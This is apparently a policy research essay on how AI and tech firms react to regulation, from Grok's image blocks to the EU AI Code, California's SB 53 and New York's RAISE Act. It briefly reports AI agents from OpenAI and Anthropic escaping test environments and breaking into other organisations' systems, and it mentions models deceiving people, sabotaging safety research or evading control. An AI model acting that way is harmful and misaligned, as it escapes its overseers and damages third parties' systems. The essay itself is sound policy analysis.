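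The blocks on xAI's chatbot Grok came closer to a safety rule, because governments objected to what the model produced. Around the start of 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X were using Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. X first limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within a week. Britain, the EU and California opened investigations.

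In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also promised to stop Grok from generating such images in places where they were illegal. The Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks within about two weeks of imposing them, and Indonesia lifted its block conditionally on 1 February. Journalists still got sexualised images from Grok afterwards, so xAI's compliance was incomplete.

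xAI changed its product within days, even though Musk had called the criticism an excuse for censorship and the company has less of a reputation for caution than its rivals. The three countries that blocked Grok probably provided little of its revenue, so the publicity and the investigations in much larger markets are likely to have mattered more. The governments' demands were also easy to meet, since xAI only had to remove a feature that few people would defend publicly.

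### Technology firms that carried out their threats

Threats to withdraw have been more serious in disputes over paying for news. In 2021 Australia was about to pass a law that could force Google and Facebook to negotiate payments to publishers, with an arbitrator setting the price if they failed to agree. In January Google told a Senate committee that it would have "no real choice" but to close its search engine in Australia. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, replied that Australia didn't respond to threats, and Microsoft offered to expand its rival search engine, Bing. Google then signed deals with large publishers and kept its search engine running. Leaving would have been very expensive, because its Australian business brought in more than A$4 billion a year.

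Facebook carried out its threat on 18 February, when it blocked news for Australian users. It also took down pages belonging to health departments and emergency services. Five days later it agreed to restore news, after the government offered amendments. These required the treasurer to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it, and to give it a month's notice. Parliament then passed the amended law. Both companies paid publishers under private deals, and the government didn't apply the law to either of them, so it never found out how they would behave under it.

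Canada passed a similar law in June 2023, and both companies said they would remove news. Meta did so in August and has kept news off Facebook and Instagram in Canada since. Google settled in November, before the law took effect, for C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The government had earlier estimated that Google would owe about C$172 million. Google had objected mainly to what it called uncapped liability for linking to news, and the settlement gave it a fixed bill.

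Meta had much less to lose. It said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and early traffic estimates showed no clear fall in Canadians' use of Facebook after the block. By contrast, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found in *Old News, New Reality* (2024) that Canadian news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. A government that demands something on behalf of an industry can therefore hurt that industry if the firm would rather drop the product than comply.

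Google had done much the same in Spain. A 2014 Spanish law required news aggregators to pay publishers for showing extracts, and publishers couldn't waive the payment. Google News carried no advertising, so Google closed it in Spain that December but kept its search engine there. It reopened the service in 2022, after Spain changed the law to let publishers negotiate individually. *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pal, 2017) compared people who had used Google News with similar people who hadn't. After the closure, the former Google News users read about 20% less news overall, and their visits to publishers' own sites fell by about 10%.

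Unlike these firms, which gave up side products, Uber and Lyft withdrew their main product from Austin, Texas, where the city required fingerprint checks on drivers. The companies spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace the requirement, lost it in May 2016, and stopped operating in the city within two days. They returned a year later, when Texas passed a state law that overrode Austin's rule. Of all these disputes, this is the least reassuring precedent for supporters of strict AI rules, because the companies left over a safety rule and a higher level of government then removed it. But Austin was a small part of either company's business, and the companies could expect the state legislature to be more sympathetic than the city.

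### Exits after the data protection law

The GDPR is the best-studied case of firms leaving after a costly rule, because it affected so many of them at once. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law led about a third of available apps to exit, and that new app launches fell by half. It estimated that the law would reduce app use and consumer benefit by about a third each in the long run.

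These are very large effects, but they mostly concern small developers. A day of legal work may not be worthwhile for an app that took a few weekends to write and has a hundred users. The estimates also depend partly on comparing the periods before and after the law took effect in May 2018, and Google was tightening its own requirements for apps that year.

Some American newspapers with little to earn from European readers also left the European market. Two months after the GDPR took effect, more than 1,000 American news sites were still blocking European visitors, by one web developer's count. Facebook and Google continued to operate in Europe, although they were among the companies most exposed to the law.

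Large firms may have gained an advantage over smaller competitors. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated, largely because Facebook's and Google's relative shares grew.

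### What separates the cases

| Case | Importance to the firm | Cost of the demand | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search, Australia | Core product | Rose with use or bargaining | Google stayed and made deals |
| Facebook news, Australia | Side product | Rose with use or bargaining | Facebook blocked news, then returned after amendments |
| Facebook and Instagram news, Canada | Side product | Rose with use or bargaining | Meta has blocked news since 2023 |
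| Google Search, Canada | Core product | Capped by a settlement | Google stayed |
| Google News, Spain | Side product | Rose with use | Google left for over seven years |
| Uber and Lyft, Austin | Core product, small market | Rose with the number of drivers | Both left for a year |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Core product | Mostly fixed | OpenAI complied in four weeks |
| Grok, South-East Asia | One feature of a core product | Mostly fixed | xAI complied in days or weeks |

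A product's importance to the firm predicts most of these outcomes. Google fought hard over search but kept it available, and it closed Google News quickly. This may also explain why Meta has kept AI models out of the EU for longer than OpenAI has. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and gave Llama away, so it lost few sales by withholding it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so they lose subscriptions with every month of delay.

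Whether a rule's cost rises with use also matters. When a law charges for every link or extract, the total grows as a service becomes more popular, and nobody can be sure how large it will get. Google accepted a large bill in Canada once the amount was fixed. Most of the cost of testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities is the same whether a thousand or a hundred million people use it, so a testing rule is less likely to make a large developer withdraw than the news laws were. A rule that made developers pay for all the harm their models caused would be more like the news laws, since the cost would rise with use.

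Fixed costs already make small countries with unusual rules easier to leave, and firms have a further reason to withdraw when other countries might copy a rule. Canada's law followed Australia's, and Meta's block showed other governments what might happen if they went further. The sums at stake in Canada were modest for a company of Meta's size, so setting an example may have been part of the purpose, though Meta didn't say so. This motive disappears once a rule covers a firm's largest markets. OpenAI had nothing to gain from making an example of Italy when 26 other EU countries had the same law.

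Governments made concessions in most of the disputes where a firm withdrew or seemed about to. Australia amended its law, Canada capped Google's payments, Spain replaced its rule and Texas overrode Austin's. When governments closed the market themselves, as in Italy and South-East Asia, the developers made most of the concessions. One likely reason is that in the news disputes the firms could do without the product for longer than publishers could do without the traffic, while in the AI disputes the developer wanted its users back and officials were content to wait. A government that can comfortably block a chatbot for a month today might find it much harder once more people depend on AI models at work and hospitals and tax offices run on them.

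## Meta's and xAI's refusals to sign

When the EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only one of its three chapters. This was a milder step than holding back a product, as Meta had done with its Llama models, because neither firm gave up European customers by refusing. The chapters differ a lot in strictness, so the firms' choices give some idea of what they objected to.

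### What the Code asks for

The AI Act states the duties of general-purpose model providers in fairly broad terms, and the Code describes in detail how a provider can meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups.

Under the transparency chapter, signers fill in a standard form for each model, with details such as its size, the kinds of data used to train it and how much energy the training took. They share parts of the form with businesses that build on the model and give other parts to the AI Office on request.

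The copyright chapter requires signers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. When they collect training data from the web, they can't bypass paywalls or use sites known for piracy, and they must respect website owners' machine-readable opt-outs. They must also reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and give copyright holders a way to complain.

The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. It has ten commitments, compared with one in each of the other chapters. A signer writes a safety framework and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control. It also protects the model against theft, reports to the AI Office on why the remaining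 risk is acceptable, and reports serious incidents, in some cases within two days. It usually has to bring in independent evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signer can't find anyone qualified.

The transparency chapter therefore asks for disclosure, the lowest step on the ladder of strictness. The safety chapter combines required testing with something close to an outside audit. The copyright chapter is harder to place because it limits what a developer can train on and has little to do with dangerous capabilities.

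### How the drafts changed

The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 2 commitments for all providers and 16 more for those with the most advanced models. The experts cut the 16 to 10 in the final Code, but they softened it less than that drop suggests, because they merged some commitments. Whistleblower protection, for example, went from being a separate commitment to being part of another.

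Some changes did reduce what signers had to do. The third draft no longer required every provider of an advanced model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, which it moved to an optional list. It also left out numerical performance indicators, which the experts had considered earlier. The final version dropped a measure that would have required developers to look into the copyright status of datasets they got from others.

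Developers had lobbied hard for a lighter Code. In early 2025 senior executives at Google and Meta publicly criticised the drafts, and in April the US government sent objections. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had much better access to the drafters than other participants did. Organisations representing authors and publishers later complained that the final copyright chapter was too weak. It's hard to tell which changes came from industry pressure and which from the drafters' own doubts, but overall they suited developers, although the requirement for outside evaluators survived.

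These concessions didn't persuade Meta to sign. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the company wouldn't sign the draft as it then stood, and in July he said it wouldn't sign the final version either. Meta's case shows that softening a text doesn't always bring in the firm that complains most. The concessions may still have kept other firms on board, since Google had also been critical and did sign.

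### What a signature is worth

Following the Code gives signers less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance with the AI Act in other ways, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Non-signers must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signers could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

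The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office to meet the standards. A firm that refused to sign in July 2025 therefore gave up an advantage that would be worth little for at least a year.

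Refusing to sign the Code of Practice also saved Meta little. Meta had to comply with the EU's AI Act anyway, so signing would have cost it only the difference between the Code's measures and whatever else it did to satisfy the Act. For example, if following the Code cost a developer $50 million a year and its own approach cost $40 million, signing would add only $10 million a year. Refusing to pay that would be very weak evidence that the developer would leave the EU over a law that cost it $50 million a year.

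### Meta's reasons

Kaplan announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the EU to pause the Act, and said he shared their fear that it would hold back AI in Europe. He didn't threaten to leave the EU or disobey the Act, or single out any chapter of the Code.

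His complaint that the Code exceeds the Act has some basis. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them but doesn't require outsiders to take part, whereas the Code usually does. However, a firm that thinks one measure goes too far can comply with the Act in another way. The French developer Mistral signed the Code despite also signing the businesses' letter asking for the Act to be delayed.

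Meta refused to sign any of the Code's three chapters, even the one on transparency, which mostly involves filling in a form. If it had only found the Code too strict, it could have signed that chapter and refused the others. Its refusal suggests that it objected to the EU's approach as a whole, or at least saw some benefit in appearing to.

Meta was already in a wider dispute with the EU. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that he would work with President Trump to resist governments that were "going after American companies". In April the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, and Kaplan compared the decision to a tariff. The US government also criticised the Code, so refusing to sign it probably did Meta no harm in Washington. American politics may have made refusal easier, but it clearly didn't make it necessary, since OpenAI, Anthropic,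 Google, Microsoft and Amazon had the same government and signed.

Meta's business model offers another explanation. A developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model such as Llama and has trouble seeing what people do with them, so the Code's duties to monitor a model after release would be harder to meet. But Mistral published the weights of many of its models and signed. Meta's switch to a closed model with Muse Spark also removed much of this difficulty for its most advanced work, yet the company was still missing from the Commission's list in September 2026. (It might gain little by signing so late.)

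Copyright may have played some part in Meta's refusal. Authors were suing the company in the United States over its use of books from pirate libraries, and the Code's copyright chapter would have required it to avoid piracy sites when collecting material from the web. But Anthropic faced a similar lawsuit at the time and signed the whole Code, so the risk of litigation doesn't explain why the two firms chose differently.

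### Why xAI signed only the safety chapter

On 31 July 2025 xAI announced that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly an over-reach". The European Commission notes that, because xAI signed only the one chapter, it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

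xAI accepted the safety chapter, which required dangerous-capability tests, outside evaluators, security against theft and reports on each model. It refused the other two chapters, a form and a set of rules about data. The safety chapter almost certainly required the most staff time of the three, so if strictness alone had determined xAI's choice, one would expect it to have refused that chapter and accepted the others.

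But staff time may not be the largest cost. The Act's preamble says that providers selling models in the EU should follow EU copyright rules wherever they train them. A developer can't easily train a separate model for Europe, so if the rules kept it from using some valuable data, its models might get worse for all its customers. The training rule in the invented example was similar, since most of its cost fell on sales elsewhere. Safety tests don't make a model less useful unless they find a problem, so the copyright chapter might have cost xAI more overall than the safety chapter. xAI published no estimate, and Google evidently thought the cost bearable, even though it had also complained that parts of the Code departed from EU copyright law.

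xAI objected much more to rules about data and disclosure than to rules about severe risks. Its other behaviour is consistent with this. Musk had supported SB 1047, and in May 2026 xAI agreed to let CAISI test its models, but it also sued California over a law requiring developers to describe their training data.

xAI may instead have expected lax enforcement, or planned to do the minimum, and signed the safety chapter to gain a reputation for caring about safety without having to do much. Its record on an earlier promise gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

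### The promises made in Seoul

Meta and xAI were among 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signer promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Signers had to define in it the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

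On paper, the Seoul commitments were stricter than the Code in one respect, because the signers promised to halt development in some circumstances. But each company set its own threshold and judged whether a model had crossed it, and nobody could fine a company that broke its promise. Meta signed in Seoul but refused to sign the Code a year later, which suggests that it cared about who would enforce a promise at least as much as about what it had to promise.

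Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the deadline. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would hold back a "high risk" model until it had reduced the danger, and stop developing a "critical risk" model if it couldn't reduce the danger.

xAI published an eight-page draft on the day the summit opened. The draft applied only to future models that it wasn't yet developing, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. That deadline passed on 10 May 2025 without one, as the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out. In July xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish. It finally published both a report on Grok 4 and a full framework on 20 August, more than three months late. The AI Act's duties had begun less than three weeks earlier, so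 the law may have moved xAI where the Seoul promise hadn't, although the timing could be a coincidence.

Outside reviewers rated both firms poorly. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses developers' risk management, gave Meta 22% and xAI 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 35%, and Google DeepMind got 20%. That month the Future of Life Institute's safety index gave both Meta and xAI a D, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. Both reviews came before xAI's final framework, which also drew criticism. One of its criteria for releasing a model was that the model lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

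A signature is also weak evidence of a firm's safety work. SaferAI rated Google's risk management slightly below Meta's, although Google signed the whole Code and Meta signed none of it. Mistral also signed the whole Code, although it had published no framework by the Seoul deadline. An advocate who weakened a demand to get one more signature might therefore gain very little safety.

### What refusing has cost

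Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against every provider, whether or not it signed the Code. Its powers range from requesting information to restricting a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, 3% would be nearly $5 billion.

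The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's earlier supervision as very cooperative. Mätzler reads the requests as showing that the office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. If that's right, Meta still has to meet the Code's standards, and explain how it does so, despite refusing to sign.

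The office required some developers of the most advanced models to answer safety questions about how they would stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. More than 30 companies also got questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the copyright questions went to developers that hadn't published the required form on their training data or hadn't answered informal enquiries. She also said some leading developers didn't get the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

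The Commission sent formal questions about copyright to developers that had ignored its informal ones. If they ignore those too, it can repeat the demand and eventually fine them for not answering.

It isn't clear whether Meta or xAI received any of these requests. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Borak (2026) wrote that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia, and that the requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them. None replied immediately, but this doesn't show whether they answered the Commission.

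OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole Code, are the only companies publicly known to have received follow-up questions. In October the Commission asked them about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both companies replied and that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January.

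The investigations might fail. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during internal tests. The Commission could still argue that the companies poorly assessed the risks of their research.

So OpenAI and Anthropic have faced scrutiny despite signing the Code, and Meta and xAI have not visibly faced more for refusing. This is weak evidence that refusing has no consequences, because the Commission had an obvious reason to start with OpenAI and Anthropic, had held its powers for only four months, and may be asking Meta similar questions privately. It has also begun to speak more bluntly. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*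 (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this warning as new for the Commission in connection with specific incidents.

The effect of heavier enforcement is not yet known. In an open letter, three research and campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also warned that the strictest duties depend on what providers say about themselves, and asked the EU to build its own capacity to check those statements. A developer's refusal to let officials verify its claims would be a much better test of the withdrawal argument than a refusal to sign a code.

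Neither Meta nor xAI is known to have cut its AI business in the EU because of the Code or the new powers. Meta brought its Muse agent there in December 2026, and xAI continued to offer Grok. A week after refusing the Code, Meta did announce that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU, because of a separate law on their transparency. Google had already announced the same. Meta and Google were evidently willing to give up a small line of business over a rule they found unworkable, but Meta kept its AI products in the EU under a law that it had criticised at least as loudly.

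### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The developers that signed it promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also commits signers to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

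The declaration contains no penalties and no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Google, Meta and xAI didn't, and neither did the US government, although its treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

Google's absence from the Paris list is hard to attribute to strictness, because Google had already signed the whole Code, which is far more demanding and is backed by law. Amazon also signed the Code and is missing from the list. Fear of displeasing Washington is a possible reason for these absences, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on the list.

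The firms may also not have got round to signing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies on the day of the meeting and invited more to join. The Dutch list a day later had nine governments, including Britain and Japan, but only nine companies, because the Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer appeared. A name can be missing because of a slow legal department, a disagreement about one sentence or a clerical error. Kaplan's statement of July 2025 is much stronger evidence of refusal than a missing name, because he said what Meta had decided and gave reasons.

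Zuckerberg, Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai all signed the White House accord six weeks before the Paris meeting. The accord provides for external audits, a firmer commitment to outside checking than the one in the Paris Call. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that a committee of each company's directors is to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to its text, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

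### Which explanation fits

| Text | Strictest demand | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Halt development if risks are intolerable | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed, then missed a deadline |
| Code: transparency | Document each model | Signed | Signed | Refused | Refused |
| Code: copyright | Limit training data | Signed | Signed | Refused | Refused |
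| Code: safety and security | Test models, usually with outside evaluators | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| White House accord, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Disclose risks and be able to shut models down | Signed | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The table doesn't show the pattern we would expect if strictness decided whether firms sign, with mild texts accepted and demanding ones refused. Meta accepted an outside auditor in Washington but refused to fill in a form for the EU, and xAI accepted safety tests but not disclosure.

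Politics seems to be the best explanation for Meta's refusal, particularly its long-running dispute with EU regulators, more than loyalty to the US government. Meta signed comparable or stricter promises when other governments asked. But strictness, in the sense of enforceability, could still explain the refusal. The Code is the only text in the table that a regulator uses to enforce a law with large fines, so Meta may have been avoiding commitments that someone could hold it to. If so, it would resist any enforceable rule, and a government that wanted its signature would have to give up enforcement. Meta's business model probably mattered less.

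The subject of the demand best explains xAI's refusal. xAI gave that reason itself, and its choice of chapters and later lawsuit are consistent with it. Politics is a weak explanation, because a firm that wanted to defy Brussels would hardly have signed the longest chapter of the Code. xAI's poor record on the Seoul deadline is a reason to doubt how much work it intended to put into that chapter, but it doesn't change which parts of the Code xAI objected to.

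The refusals don't seem to have driven other firms out of the Code, though firms that had agreed to follow it might have resented competing with one that hadn't. Three days after Meta's refusal, Anthropic announced that it would sign, and Google made the same announcement nine days later. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signers. By September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI for the one chapter it had signed. The names that had disappeared belonged to small firms, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were all still listed.

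The AI Act probably helped keep the signers in the Code. It bound Meta as well, so they weren't giving a rival much of an advantage by following the Code. If the Code had been a purely voluntary pledge, with no law binding companies that refused to sign, a large competitor's refusal might have given the others a better reason to leave.

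## State safety laws that developers opposed and then came under

A developer can refuse to sign a voluntary code, but it can't opt out of a law that applies where it does business. California and New York have enacted safety laws for frontier models despite objections from parts of the industry. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, so only the California law has a record of compliance so far.

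### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must:

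- publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about its compliance
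- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against those who go to the authorities

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

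SB 53 makes the safety promises that developers choose to make binding, but it sets no safety standard of its own. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). They can change their frameworks at any time, provided they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

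Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue over breaches, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any firm that counts as large, compared with the EU's ceiling of 3%.

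### How opposition changed the bill

The Assembly committee listed the ways legislators had softened the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also replaced public risk assessments of models that firms use internally with confidential summaries, and counted some kinds of incident only if they caused harm.

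The removal of the audits is direct evidence of the selection effect, because they were the strictest part of the bill and legislators cut them before any developer had to decide whether to accept them.

Anthropic was the only large developer to endorse the bill. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company said it did so because developers like itself should be transparent about how they manage catastrophic risks. It also liked the flexibility the law left them. Wiener had written to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for their views, and most industry executives stayed publicly neutral, according to Project Liberty's newsletter.

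Much of the opposition came from trade associations. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association among the opponents. Google and Meta belong to the last of these, so a firm that was publicly neutral may still have had objections. Another association, the Chamber of Progress, warned in a letter that uncertainty about the law "could push critical AI development efforts out of state or abroad". It also criticized a $100 million computing-cost threshold that the bill no longer contained.

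In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He noted that OpenAI had said it would sign the Code and had committed to working with CAISI, and argued that bodies like CAISI could do testing "that a state simply cannot do". He warned that a liability regime might push start-ups out of California, but did not say OpenAI would leave.

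OpenAI was thus using its cooperation with the EU and the US federal government to argue for lighter rules in California, as the models of voluntary agreements would predict. This gave it a reason to keep cooperating while it fought the bill, because the argument would have failed if it had stopped cooperating.

The final law included a small part of the request. Developers can follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if the Office of Emergency Services recognises the federal one as at least equivalent. Signing the EU Code is not an accepted substitute, and the publication duties apply whichever standard developers follow.

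### What developers did once the law applied

Anthropic published its framework for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, before the law took effect. Google, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks of some kind before 2026, so they were already familiar with the law's central duty. Neither these firms nor OpenAI are known to have withdrawn a product from California because of the law.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first public allegation of a breach. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this category required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI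 had released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was clear. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

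On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53 and says is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". Its Preparedness Framework continues alongside the new document and includes practices that go further. A developer that breaks a promise made only in its voluntary policy may now face less legal danger, although misleading statements about risk would still be illegal.

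A law that penalises broken promises gives firms a reason to promise less in the document it covers. OpenAI may have kept its voluntary policy separate from its legal framework for this reason, but Anthropic, which had supported the law, did the same. The separation may simply be what a careful lawyer would recommend. A government that wants ambitious frameworks probably has to set some of their content itself.

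Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticised the law for providing no systematic way to check whether firms follow their frameworks. Enforcement has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Firms have published the right documents, which is good evidence that they accept the duty to publish but, without systematic checks, much weaker evidence that they do everything the documents describe.

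### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the stricter Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Critics said, as they had about California's SB 1047, that developers might keep their best models out of the state. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the bill, replied that developers would have no economic reason to do so, because its requirements were light and New York's economy was large.

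*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that technology companies lobbied Hochul to change the RAISE Act. She signed it on 19 December 2025, only after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators passed the amendments in March 2026, and she signed them on the 27th, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

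| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No equivalent ban |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
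| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most important provision the bill lost was its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the only part that could have stopped a launch. The final law "closely tracks" California's in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). But it kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, so the department could make the law stricter later without a new vote.

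OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signing while calling for a federal law. Nobody yet knows how developers will behave under the Act, because its duties do not begin until 1 January 2027. The predictions that developers would keep models out of New York have not come true, but they were responses to an earlier version that will never take effect.

### Campaign money and federal override

Opponents of state laws committed the most money to elections. In August 2025, the month before SB 53 passed, technology interests announced three large super PACs, according to *AI companies policy advocacy* (2025). A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give money directly to candidates. The best known, Leading the Future, started with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's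 president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own committee to support candidates for state office in California.

Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. This could discourage other legislators from writing similar bills even if it didn't change the RAISE Act. However, Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation. Brockman's donations were personal, so they are evidence of what one of OpenAI's leaders wanted but not necessarily of what the company would do if he lost.

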